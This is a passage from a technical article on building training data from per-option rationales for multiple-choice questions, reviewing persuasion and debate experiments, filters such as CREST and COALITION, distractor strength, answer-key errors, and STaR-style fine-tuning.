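The main experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds* used 50 questions from CommonsenseQA and 50 from Social IQA, a dataset about social situations. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the gold answer and one randomly chosen distractor. People rated how plausible each option was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination of option and arguments, giving 3,000 ratings. Seventeen models produced another 13,600.

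One question is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for this option on the grounds that a bedroom is private and quiet, and against it on the grounds that people in many households share bedrooms, which makes privacy hard to ensure. In both cases it only described circumstances in which the option would be a good or bad answer, without adding any evidence about the person in the question.

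The table gives the mean ratings for CommonsenseQA. The ratings without a rationale are worked back from the changes that the researchers report.

| Raters | Option | No rationale | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | gold answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| People | distractor | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |
| OpenAI models | gold answer | 4.30 | 4.55 | 2.56 | 3.76 |
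| OpenAI models | distractor | 2.24 | 3.27 | 1.48 | 2.49 |
| Other models | gold answer | 3.64 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.28 |
| Other models | distractor | 2.40 | 3.32 | 1.94 | 2.70 |

The "argument for" column is the closest to the training method, in which every option has a rationale in its favour. Without rationales, people rated the gold answer an average of 1.94 points above the distractor. When GPT-4o wrote a supporting rationale for each, the gap shrank by almost half, to 1.05 points.

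People rated the gold answer lower after reading an argument for it. The researchers suggest that when readers see an obvious answer defended as "plausible", they infer that it is no better than plausible. The raters may also have differed, since the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Comparing ratings after arguments for an answer with ratings after arguments against it avoids this problem, because both were collected in the new study. For distractors, these ratings differ by 0.90 points, a large effect on a five-point scale.

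A supporting argument raised models' ratings of the distractor more than people's. The increase was about one point for OpenAI's models and 0.92 for the others, compared with 0.45 for people. Models' occasional preference for text from their own family can explain only a small part of the effect, since ratings from other companies' models rose almost as much. The length of a rationale made little difference to either people or models.

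A higher rating does not always mean that the reader would choose the option. Ni tested choices directly, using 300 four-option questions that the model Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven screening attempts. For each question, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the most persuasive case it could for the wrong option that was most tempting to Qwen. Opus sometimes corrected itself at the end, and Ni deleted these corrections. Like GPT-3.5 in the EDIT experiments, strong models still seem prone to challenging a false argument. Before each argument, Ni placed a short note naming the wrong option, such as "The answer is B", and attributed the note to the session's organiser, a professor or another participant.

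Qwen got 0.9% of these questions wrong without any advice. When the note and the false argument came before the question, it got 67.2% wrong, averaged over notes from the organiser and the participant. When they came after the options, it got 40.4% wrong. The note alone had a much smaller effect. Qwen got 21.7% wrong when the note came after the options, and fewer when it came before the question. In a differently worded version of the experiment, adding unrelated sentences to the note made Qwen slightly less likely to follow it, so the extra text alone did not cause the larger effect.

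Notes from the organiser or a professor were much more effective than notes from a participant, but someone checking training data would not normally see such an endorsement. The closest condition is a note, placed after the options, from another participant who is unsure of the answer. In that condition, the false argument raised the error rate from 6.6% to 21.0%, which is still a lot for questions that Qwen could reliably answer. Ni tested only one model, though, and cites another study in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so the choice of model checker could matter more than anything in the prompt.

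### Choosing between opposed arguments

Researchers have used debate experiments to test whether readers can tell an argument for the right answer from one for a wrong answer. In debate, a proposed way to supervise models that know more than their supervisors, two debaters argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment whose arguments most resemble a set of rationales. Fourteen professional writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the correct answer to a question or its most tempting distractor. Each argument came with short extracts from the story and did not reply to the other side. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for, and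 the bonus was five times higher if that answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds to answer, too little time to read the story. With the story alone, they were right between 63% and 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers selected the distractor. Adding the extracts raised this to between 72% and 74%. Then adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to between 68% and 72%. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they came to distrust the arguments and ignored them. The judges also slightly favoured longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although the arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long.

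The writers' arguments didn't respond to each other, which might have made the false ones harder to spot. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments but again found no benefit.

Later experiments used models as the debaters and got better results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection of stories. Only the debaters could read the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified or unverified. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued about COVID-19 claims and had reference sources to cite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026),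 Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. All three papers also tested a version in which the reader hears from a single adviser, who is wrong about half the time.

| Experiment | One side only: accuracy before and after | Both sides: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
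| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

(For Khan and colleagues, "before" is the accuracy of people who saw no arguments at all. Carro and colleagues deliberately included many people who started with a false belief, which is why the initial accuracy is so low.)

In each experiment, people did better after reading both sides than after reading one. The size of the benefit varies, probably in part because the experiments differ in the evidence available. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which it is correct. CommonsenseQA rationales have no source text to quote, so people would probably judge them less well than the 88% from Khan and colleagues suggests. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, more than two in five people still chose the wrong answer after reading a debate.

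Rahman and colleagues' results show that reading only one side's argument is risky. About half of the people who started with the right answer switched when an adviser argued for the wrong one. True arguments were more persuasive, as 75% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched when an adviser argued for the right one.

More persuasive writing made this problem worse. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of an argument and used a model to pick the most convincing. As the arguments became more persuasive, a model judge that read both sides became more accurate, because the arguments for correct answers improved more than those for wrong ones. A judge that heard from only one adviser became less accurate, because in that setting the arguments for wrong answers improved more. They suggest that models trained to be honest start out bad at defending false answers and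 so have more room to improve at it. A developer who samples several rationales per option and keeps the most convincing should expect a similar drop in accuracy from any checker who reads them one at a time.

The way a model learns to argue may also affect how easy its arguments are to judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares models trained to win debates with models trained to persuade as lone advisers. In one test, the judge saw two opposing arguments from the same kind of model, and each side had a single turn, so neither could answer the other. The judge was equally accurate with both kinds of model at the start of training, but later became more accurate with the debate-trained models, even though the format was the same. Ordinary models asked to write a rationale for an assigned answer have not had this training.

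Reading debates helped model judges less consistently than it helped people. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. So a small model that answers well by itself may get worse at recognising the right answer after reading the arguments.

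### Convincing rationales for wrong options

A convincing rationale for a wrong option is a hard negative, a wrong example that a model could easily mistake for a right one. The rationale for "mouth" in the grapes question is an easy negative, because few models would write it and few readers would believe it. The one for "super market" is harder, because all its statements are true. In principle, a model trained with DPO learns a more useful distinction from harder negatives, but a checker is also more likely to approve them by mistake.

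It is safest to take the label from the answer key and have the checker judge only whether each statement is true and which option the text supports, not which rationale is more convincing. If the checker does have to choose between options, the debate experiments support showing it the competing rationales together. Dropping low-confidence judgements also helps. When Khan and colleagues dropped the 35% of judgements with the lowest confidence, people who read a fixed debate were right 94% of the time. Carro and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 61.3% to 74.0% when they kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

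A model that checks rationales can also answer the question before it sees the rationale. Ni tried this on questions that Qwen answered correctly only some of the time. When Qwen's first answer was right, a false argument led to an error in 40.2% of cases if the prompt left out that answer, and in 20.5% if it included the answer and reasoning. But including the earlier reasoning also meant that Qwen corrected fewer of its mistakes. When its first answer was wrong, a correct note with a sound explanation fixed 71.4% of its answers with the earlier reasoning in the prompt, compared with 95.0% without it.

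Sometimes a wrong-option rationale is convincing because the answer key is wrong. If a rationale persuades a checker who had first agreed with the key, a person should review the question before the rationale goes into the rejected set. The rationale may be one of the most useful negatives in the dataset, or it may be a correct argument that DPO would train the model to avoid.

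## Sorting rationales into training targets and rejected examples

The simplest way to sort the rationales is by the answer key. The rationale for the correct answer becomes an SFT target, and the others become rejected examples. This takes no extra computation, but it sorts rationales only by which option they support, not by how well they support it.

The grapes question shows two ways this can go wrong. The rule accepts the rationale about refrigerated carts because it ends with the gold answer, and SFT then teaches the model a false claim. The rule correctly rejects the "super market" rationale, which doesn't answer the question, but DPO will push the model away from the whole text, including the true statement that grapes stay in the shop until someone pays. Mentioning the same fact in the grocery cart rationale might reduce this effect, but the DPO collapse in the EDIT experiments is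 a reason to limit how much the two texts overlap.

Flawed reasoning often ends in the right answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in responses from two models of seven to eight billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning, and people checked its verdicts. When the questions had two options, 24.1% of responses reached the gold answer through flawed reasoning. With ten options the figure was 9.5%, because a bad argument is less likely to reach the gold answer by luck. The models wrote these responses without seeing the gold answer. But a model told to argue for the gold answer will nearly always reach it, so checking its final answers against the key filters out almost none of its bad arguments.

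### Testing a rationale on every option

The best-documented filter is CREST, from *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024, revised 2025). For each question, the model samples 16 rationales at a temperature of 0.8 without being given an answer, and the researchers label them afterwards. The results therefore show how well the sorting works on freely sampled rationales, and may not carry over to those written to justify a given answer.

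Each rationale gets two scores. For the answer score, the model picks an option based on the question and the rationale. The score is 1 if it picks the gold answer and 0 otherwise. For the option score, the model uses the same rationale to classify each option in turn as correct or incorrect. The score is the number of options it classifies correctly, so the maximum for a five-option question is 5.

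One CommonsenseQA question is about what a person needs a connection to in order to share files. The correct answer is "computer network", and "wires" is one of the incorrect options. One rationale scored 5. It briefly described four of the five options, including these two, and ended with the correct answer. Another rationale also ended with the correct answer, but it included the claim that wires connect people to a network and let them share files. It scored 2 because a reader could just as easily conclude that the answer is "wires".

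A rationale becomes an SFT target if it meets two conditions:

answer score = 1, and option score ≥ F − t

F is the number of options, and t is the tolerance, the number of mistaken judgements the developer will accept. With five options and a tolerance of 2, a rationale needs the right answer and an option score of at least 3.

A middling option score means little without the answer score. A model that labels every option "not correct" scores four out of five. A rationale that consistently supports one distractor scores three, because only the judgements about that distractor and the gold answer are wrong. About 60% of the CommonsenseQA rationales with a wrong answer scored exactly three. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak acknowledge the related weakness that a correct judgement about a distractor counts as much as one about the gold answer.

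The researchers built two kinds of preference pair for DPO. In a correctness pair, the chosen rationale leads to the gold answer and the rejected one does not. In a consistency pair, both lead to the gold answer, but the chosen one has a higher option score. The simple rule cannot produce consistency pairs because it rates all correct-option rationales equally. On ReClor, the exam dataset from the PODA experiments, the best mixture was 60% consistency pairs and 40% correctness pairs.

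The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B in percent. ARC-Challenge is the harder part of the ARC science test.

| Training | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt, no reasoning) | 55.3 | 77.2 | 70.8 |
| SFT on every rationale with the right answer | 64.4 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
| SFT on filtered rationales | 66.1 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| SFT on filtered rationales, then DPO | 69.5 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
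| SFT on answer labels alone | 77.4 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| SFT on answer labels alone, then DPO on rationales | 79.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Models trained on filtered SFT targets were slightly more accurate on all three datasets. On ReClor, the best tolerance was 3 out of 4, which removed only the 224 of 34,520 rationales (0.6%) with an option score of zero. Removing so few is unlikely to have caused the 1.7-point gain, which amounts to 17 of the 1,000 test questions. On CommonsenseQA, the best tolerance was 2, which removed about 8% of the rationales and gained 0.8 points. Keeping only rationales with a perfect option score left 42% of the CommonsenseQA set, and the resulting model was less accurate than with a tolerance of 2 but more accurate than with no filter.

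On ReClor and CommonsenseQA, DPO gave larger gains than filtering. ReClor's test set has an easy part, whose questions contain biases that a model can exploit, and a hard part without them. As the share of consistency pairs in the mixture rose, accuracy improved on the hard part and tended to fall on the easy part. One would expect this if consistency pairs make a model rely less on superficial cues.

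GPT-4o also rated the trained models' rationales for 100 ReClor questions from 1 to 5 on robustness, correctness, and efficiency. Robustness measures whether the reasoning is free of contradictions and holds generally, correctness measures whether the final answer is right, and efficiency measures whether the reasoning avoids unnecessary steps.

| Training | Robustness | Correctness | Efficiency |
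|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on every rationale with the right answer | 2.66 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| SFT on filtered rationales | 2.92 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| Filtered SFT, then DPO on correctness pairs only | 2.81 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| Filtered SFT, then DPO on both kinds of pair | 2.95 | 3.51 | 3.33 |

Correctness pairs alone improved the answers but made the reasoning slightly less robust, and adding consistency pairs reversed that loss. The differences are small, and a single model did the rating. Even the best robustness score is just under 3, the rating for reasoning with some minor inconsistencies.

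### Why answer labels alone did better on ReClor

On ReClor, Llama scored 77.4% when trained on answer labels without rationales and 69.5% when trained with CREST. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak ran the same comparison on Gemma 7B and Phi-2. Across the three models and three datasets, training on labels alone did better in six of nine cases. The gap was widest for Gemma on ReClor, at 81.9% to 70.0%.

One likely reason is that, before fine-tuning, the models were bad at writing out their reasoning on ReClor questions. With examples in the prompt, Llama got 55.3% when it answered directly and 40.6% when it wrote out its reasoning first. CREST trains a model on its own rationales, so it starts from this weaker ability, whereas training on labels starts from direct answering. On CommonsenseQA, where writing out the reasoning made almost no difference to Llama (70.8% directly, 71.3% with reasoning), CREST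 did slightly better than training on labels.

The two methods also learn from different questions. Label training uses every question in the training set, but CREST has no SFT target for questions where all 16 attempts fail, which are presumably the hardest. Finally, ReClor's biased questions may favour label training, because a model that only has to output a letter can learn a cue directly, without writing an argument that agrees with it. The researchers did not test these last two explanations.

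The last row of the accuracy table is more encouraging for rationales. The researchers applied DPO to the label-trained model using pairs of rationales, then tested it with letter-only answers. Accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.3% on ReClor and improved for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Training on pairs of rationales may therefore help a model choose answers even when it writes no reasoning. Current models reason much better than these did, so the gap between labels and rationales could well be smaller now, but a developer who mainly wants accuracy should first train a label-only model as a baseline.

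CREST's answer score needs a small change for answer-conditioned rationales. If a rationale ends with "The answer is mouth", a model will probably pick "mouth" regardless of the reasoning. The developer should delete that last sentence before scoring, as in the compliance test. The option score is worth the extra computation, since both scores together took 3.2 of the procedure's roughly 42 GPU hours on ReClor.

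### Scores that measure degrees of quality

CREST counts right and wrong judgements. COALITION, the method of Patnaik, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion*, instead measures how probable the gold answer becomes when a model reads the rationale. The researchers trained two copies of the same small model on different halves of a dataset so that they would reason differently. Each copy writes a rationale, and both copies then revise it. A separately trained version of the model computes the probability of the gold answer after each rationale. The rationale with the higher probability becomes the chosen text and the other becomes the rejected one, but only if the chosen rationale passes this test:

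P(gold answer | question and chosen rationale) > P(gold answer | question alone)

For example, suppose the model gives the gold answer, "grocery cart", a probability of 60% without a rationale. If two rationales raise it to 90% and 70%, the developer keeps the pair and uses the 70% rationale as the rejected example, even though it also makes the gold answer more likely. If the rationales instead lower the probability to 50% and 30%, the developer discards the pair, because even the better rationale makes the gold answer less likely.

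With Llama 3 8B, COALITION reached 82.1% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 76.2% for the model without rationales. Accuracy was 77.5% when the researchers replaced the probability score with the small model's own ratings, and 77.4% when they kept the score but dropped the filter. The score and the filter therefore both seem to matter, and a small model's ratings of rationales are a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Part of the gain also comes from the procedure at test time, when a controller chooses which copy of the model writes the rationale and which revises it. One copy working without revision scored about 78.5%.

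The probability score rewards rationales that give away the answer. "The answer is grocery cart" would score close to 100% without containing any reasoning. Deleting the final sentence helps, but a text that repeats the option's name could still score well. A developer could combine the score with a check that the statements are true. The same calculation could grade wrong-option rationales by how far each one raises the probability of its own distractor. Patnaik and colleagues did not try this, but it would separate tempting arguments from silly ones.

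The data for C-APO, a method for recommending products, more closely resemble a set with a rationale for every option. In *More Than What Was Chosen*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) took the item a customer chose next and two random items the customer had not chosen. A large model wrote a rationale for recommending each item and scored its coherence with the customer's history from 1 to 7. The researchers called the rejected item with the higher score "hard" and the other one "easy", and trained the recommender to rank the chosen item first, the hard one second and the easy one last.

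The coherence scores often disagreed with the customers. Depending on the product category, the hard rejected item scored higher than the chosen one in 32% to 40% of cases, and the easy one did so in 5% to 9%. Park and colleagues dealt with this by giving each comparison a weight, which multiplies the difference that the DPO-style loss measures:

weight = Φ((a − b) / √(u² + v²))

Here a and b are the adjusted coherence scores of the preferred and the less preferred item, u and v are their uncertainties, and Φ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are 5 and 3 and both uncertainties are 1, the weight is about 0.92. If the scores are swapped, the weight is about 0.08, so the comparison has much less influence. In the researchers' tests, this weighting generally did better than the fixed ranking.

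An answer key is a more reliable label than a purchase, which may be a gift or an impulse, so there is less reason to let coherence scores override it. A high score for a rationale that supports a wrong option is still a good reason for a person to check the key.

### Weak and strong distractors

A wrong-option rationale can be well written and still be useless because nobody would choose the option. Guo and colleagues measure a distractor's strength by sampling a model's answers many times:

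strength = times the model chose this distractor ÷ times it chose any wrong option

Suppose a model answers the grapes question 20 times and picks "grocery cart" 14 times, "super market" four times, and "fruit basket" and "fruit market" once each. Six of the 20 answers are wrong, so "super market" has a strength of 0.67, the two fruit options have 0.17 each, and "mouth" has zero. If the model gets all 20 right, every strength is zero and the measure cannot rank the distractors.

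To see how strength affects training, the researchers cut MMLU-Pro questions to two options, the gold answer and one distractor. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B and tested them on ten-option questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Distractor kept for training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model being trained | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
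| Strongest for the model being trained | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

Using the weakest distractor instead of a random one lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 6.8, while using the strongest raised scores by less than a point. Avoiding very weak distractors therefore matters more than finding the strongest. Distractors that misled DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, worked slightly worse than random ones, so a developer should measure strength on the model that will be trained. When the distractors were weak, the models quickly learned to answer most training questions and wrote shorter responses, probably because they could rule out the wrong option without much reasoning.

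Guo and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each question repeatedly and gets a reward for a correct answer. The model is shown the distractors only as answer options, without prepared arguments for them. The same percentages may not apply to DPO, but the reason for avoiding weak distractors seems to carry over, since a model that would never argue for "mouth" has little to learn from a pair that rejects it.

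If a developer drops the rationale for "mouth", the option itself should stay in the question. The same researchers found that models did worse when the number of options differed between training and testing. Llama scored 58.6% on ten-option questions after training on ten options and 52.4% after training on two.

Developers can also replace weak distractors with stronger ones. In a further experiment, a model did this for medical exam questions over seven rounds. Compared with training on the original questions, training on the revised ones raised average accuracy on five medical tests from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama. But for 222 of 5,000 questions, the model proposed at least one distractor that meant the same as the gold answer, such as thiamine when the answer was vitamin B1. A check for equivalent meanings caught these; without one, a developer would use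 rationales for correct answers as rejected examples.

### Wrong answer keys and duplicates

Every filter described so far relies on the answer key being correct. If the key is wrong for a question, that question contributes a false SFT target and up to four bad DPO pairs, one of which uses the rationale for the true answer as the rejected example.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, the option that people rated most plausible differed from the answer key on 22.4% of 125 sampled CommonsenseQA questions. That overstates the number of wrong keys, because the raters saw each option by itself. When people saw all the options together, their majority vote matched the key more than 87% of the time. Many of the disputed questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the wording, so removing them would be better than correcting the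 key.

Checking every question's answer key by hand takes a lot of work, but developers can use models' answers to choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)*, a study of statistical reasoning, describes a manual review of every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The other reviewed questions were hard or depended on an image or another question, so a developer shouldn't delete every question that models get wrong.

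In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replace the distractors with unrelated city names. The choices for the grapes question might then be grocery cart, Oslo, Lima and Nairobi. If several models still fail to choose the grocery cart, a person reviews the question. This check should catch a gold answer that makes no sense, but it will probably miss a question with two good answers, because replacing the distractors removes the second one.

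A model can also check for ambiguity directly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used models to check questions against 19 rules for exam writers, including that a question should have one right answer and plausible distractors. The best models agreed with human annotators on about four in five judgements, but calling every question flawless would have been right 74% of the time. Such a checker is therefore good enough to suggest questions for review but not to delete them automatically.

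Some errors in training data are tolerable. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory (2026)* suggests that pairs with no clear winner may still be usable for preference training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are unsuitable for a test. That is plausible for scattered mistakes, but it won't hold for a systematic one, such as a false claim that one prompt produces in hundreds of rationales. The paper also warns that later datasets often inherit errors from the datasets they draw on, so a developer who combines several datasets may import the same wrong answer key more than once.

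A question that appears twice has twice the influence on training, and if one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test result will be too high. Dividing the rationales for a single question between sets causes the same problem. If the grocery cart rationale is in the training set and the mouth rationale is in the validation set, which the developer uses to choose settings, the model has already seen the answer to a validation question. Assigning each question to a set before generating any rationales prevents this, because all five rationales for a question then stay together.

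CommonsenseQA needs more care because it contains groups of questions built from the same three concepts. Questions in a group can share three options, so the safest approach is to keep each group in one split. The official test answers are also unavailable for routine use, so Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak tested on the 1,221 questions of the official development set. They took another 1,221 from the training set for validation, which left 8,520 for training.

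### From 5,000 rationales to a training set

The counts below are a made-up example for 1,000 five-option questions with one rationale per option. The loss rates are assumed, and a developer should replace them with rates measured in a trial run.

| Step | Correct-option rationales left | Wrong-option rationales left |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one rationale per option | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Remove 50 questions with doubtful keys or duplicates | 950 | 3,800 |
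| Remove texts that don't argue for the assigned option | 940 | 3,420 |
| Remove unsound targets and arguments for very weak distractors | 855 | 2,400 |
| Remove wrong-option rationales with no partner | 855 | 2,160 |
| Set aside 95 questions for validation | 760 | 1,920 |

The example assumes that 1% of correct-option rationales and 10% of wrong-option rationales don't comply with the prompt, since models are more likely to resist arguing for a wrong answer. The fifth row follows from the need to pair each wrong-option rationale with a chosen rationale for the gold answer, which only 855 of the 950 questions (90%) still have. If the losses are spread evenly, 10% of the remaining 2,400 wrong-option rationales, or 240, have no partner. The developer could recover most of these by generating another rationale for the gold answer.

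The result is 760 SFT targets and 1,920 DPO pairs, compared with 1,000 and 4,000 under the simple rule. Questions average about 2.5 pairs each, but some will have four and others one or none. A question with four pairs has four times the influence of a question with one, and its chosen rationale appears four times. If that matters, the developer can cap each question at two pairs and keep the two strongest distractors.

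## Fine-tuning on the correct-option rationales

Training on the rationales for the correct answers is simple, but the result can depend heavily on how a model wrote them. In mathematics, training works much worse with rationales from a model that was shown the answer first than with rationales written without it. Nobody has yet run the same controlled comparison on multiple-choice rationales.

### The loss and the training prompt

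Each SFT example has a prompt x, which contains the question and its options, and a target y, which contains the rationale followed by the answer. Training minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the target, and the sum runs over all the target's tokens. A token to which the model gives a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69 and one at 1% adds 4.61, so training focuses most on the tokens the model rates as unlikely. The loss excludes the question's tokens because the model only has to learn to reply.

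The loss gives rationale tokens and answer tokens equal weight. A 50-word rationale has perhaps 65 tokens, while an answer such as "grocery cart" has two or three, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the explanation and very little from the choice of answer. Training on answer labels alone puts all the weight on the choice, which may be one reason labels did so well in the CREST comparison.

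Before training on a rationale that came from an assignment prompt, the developer has to remove the line "Assigned option: grocery cart" and the instruction to argue for that option from the prompt. Otherwise, the model can lower its loss by copying the option from that line, which will be missing when it answers new questions. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule in a method that gives a model part of a reference solution as a hint after it fails a problem. The method trains the model on the improved response with the original prompt, because training with the hint would teach the model to rely on hints.

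Other parts of the prompt can stay if they will also appear at test time. Zelikman and colleagues got 68.8% on CommonsenseQA when they left worked examples in the training prompts and 60.9% when they removed them.

Deleting the assignment line changes only the prompt. The rationale still comes from a model that knew where it had to end up.

### STaR

The practice of training on a model's own rationales for known answers goes back largely to STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. It repeats five steps:

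1. The model answers every training question, writing a rationale before each answer. Ten worked examples in the prompt show it how.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the gold answer in the prompt and the model tries again. The program keeps the new rationale if it reaches the gold answer.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on both sets, without the marks.
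5. The fine-tuned model goes back to step 1, and the loop continues until accuracy stops improving.

Step 3 is called "rationalization". Without it, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it eventually stops solving new ones. Fine-tuning restarts from the original model each time to limit overfitting.

The fine-tuned model is GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set with that of a much larger model.

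| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Training questions used (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples only | 36.6 | about 0 |
| GPT-J, SFT on answer labels | 60.0 | 100 |
| GPT-J, STaR without step 3 | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-J, STaR with step 3 | 72.5 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3, SFT on answer labels | 73.0 | 100 |

This result was striking at the time because GPT-3 was about 30 times larger. It is now mainly of historical interest, since Llama 3 8B scored 70.8% in the CREST experiments before any fine-tuning.

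Step 3 added 3.7 points, although it supplied rationales for only 8.5% of the training questions. Step 1 supplied them for another 78.2%, so the model wrote about nine tenths of STaR's final dataset without seeing the answer. The comparison can't separate the effect of showing the answer from that of training on more questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, step 3 supplied 0.5% of the data and accuracy barely changed (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it).

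Some of the rationales were poor even though they reached the gold answer. Often, the model just stated that the answer must have the property in the question and asserted that its chosen option had it. For the grapes question, such a rationale would be "The answer must be a place where people put grapes before checking out. A grocery cart is such a place." Replacing step 3 with more random sampling, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, produced worse models. More of the correct answers then came from incorrect reasoning, which the filter in step 2 can't detect.

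### When rationales help and when they hurt

STaR beat training on answers alone on CommonsenseQA, but that result doesn't hold for every task. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training on rationales with training on answers alone across 18 datasets. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the answers, with up to ten attempts per question, and the researchers kept those that reached the correct answer. For each dataset, they trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on 20,000 rationales with answers and another on the answers alone. At test time, each model answered every question ten times and was scored on its most frequent answer.

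Fine-tuning on correct-option rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets and also helped on both parts of ARC. But accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, and by elimination CommonsenseQA appears to be one of them. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy fell by 9.2 points. Tuning the training settings reduced that loss to 4.7 points.

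The benefit depended on how well the label-trained model already did. The researchers fitted a line to this relationship, given here with a minus sign where the published formula has a plus, since a plus would predict a gain on every task:

change in accuracy = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy after label training

The line predicts a gain of about 19 points from rationales if label training gives 60%, a loss of about 5 if it gives 90%, and no change at around 84%. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a model that starts at 90% has little room to improve. The numbers also apply only to Llama 2 7B. Still, a developer should expect less from rationales if the label-only baseline already does well.

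To find out why rationales hurt accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless filler tokens on three of the datasets. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of label training, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not the longer output. The training rationales looked sound. GPT-4o judged 359 of 360 sampled rationales helpful, and the researchers thought it was wrong about the other one.

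Problems appeared when the trained model wrote its own rationales. The researchers read 100 rationales that led to wrong answers on questions the label-trained model got right. In 57 the reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, in 23 it only restated the question, and in two it was good but the answer contradicted it. One question asked for the topic of a news item about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference. In its rationale, the model focused on the company's decision and answered "business", but the correct label was science and technology.

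Rationales had a more consistent effect on calibration, meaning how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence as the share of the model's ten answers that agreed. On ARC-Challenge, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 31 percentage points after label training and 10 after training with rationales. Calibration was better with rationales on 12 of the 18 datasets, including some where accuracy fell.

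### The mismatch between writing and answering

The rationales in that experiment were answer-blind. Answer-conditioned rationales bring a further problem, which is easiest to see from the probabilities involved. A model that writes its reasons first reaches the gold answer with this probability:

P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

Here q is the question, a is the gold answer, r is a rationale, and the sum covers every rationale the model could write. The rationale is a latent variable: it affects the outcome, but the dataset doesn't record it. Zelikman and colleagues described STaR with this formula. TRICE, a method from *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), bases its training on it. According to Lee and colleagues, conditioning a rationale on the answer biases the learning signal, and TRICE corrects the bias by treating training as inference about the missing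 rationale.

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that the missing rationale should come from:

P(r | q, a) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r) ÷ P(a | q)

If the rationales come from this distribution, an SFT step on them moves the model, on average, towards a higher P(a | q), its probability of reaching the gold answer through any rationale.

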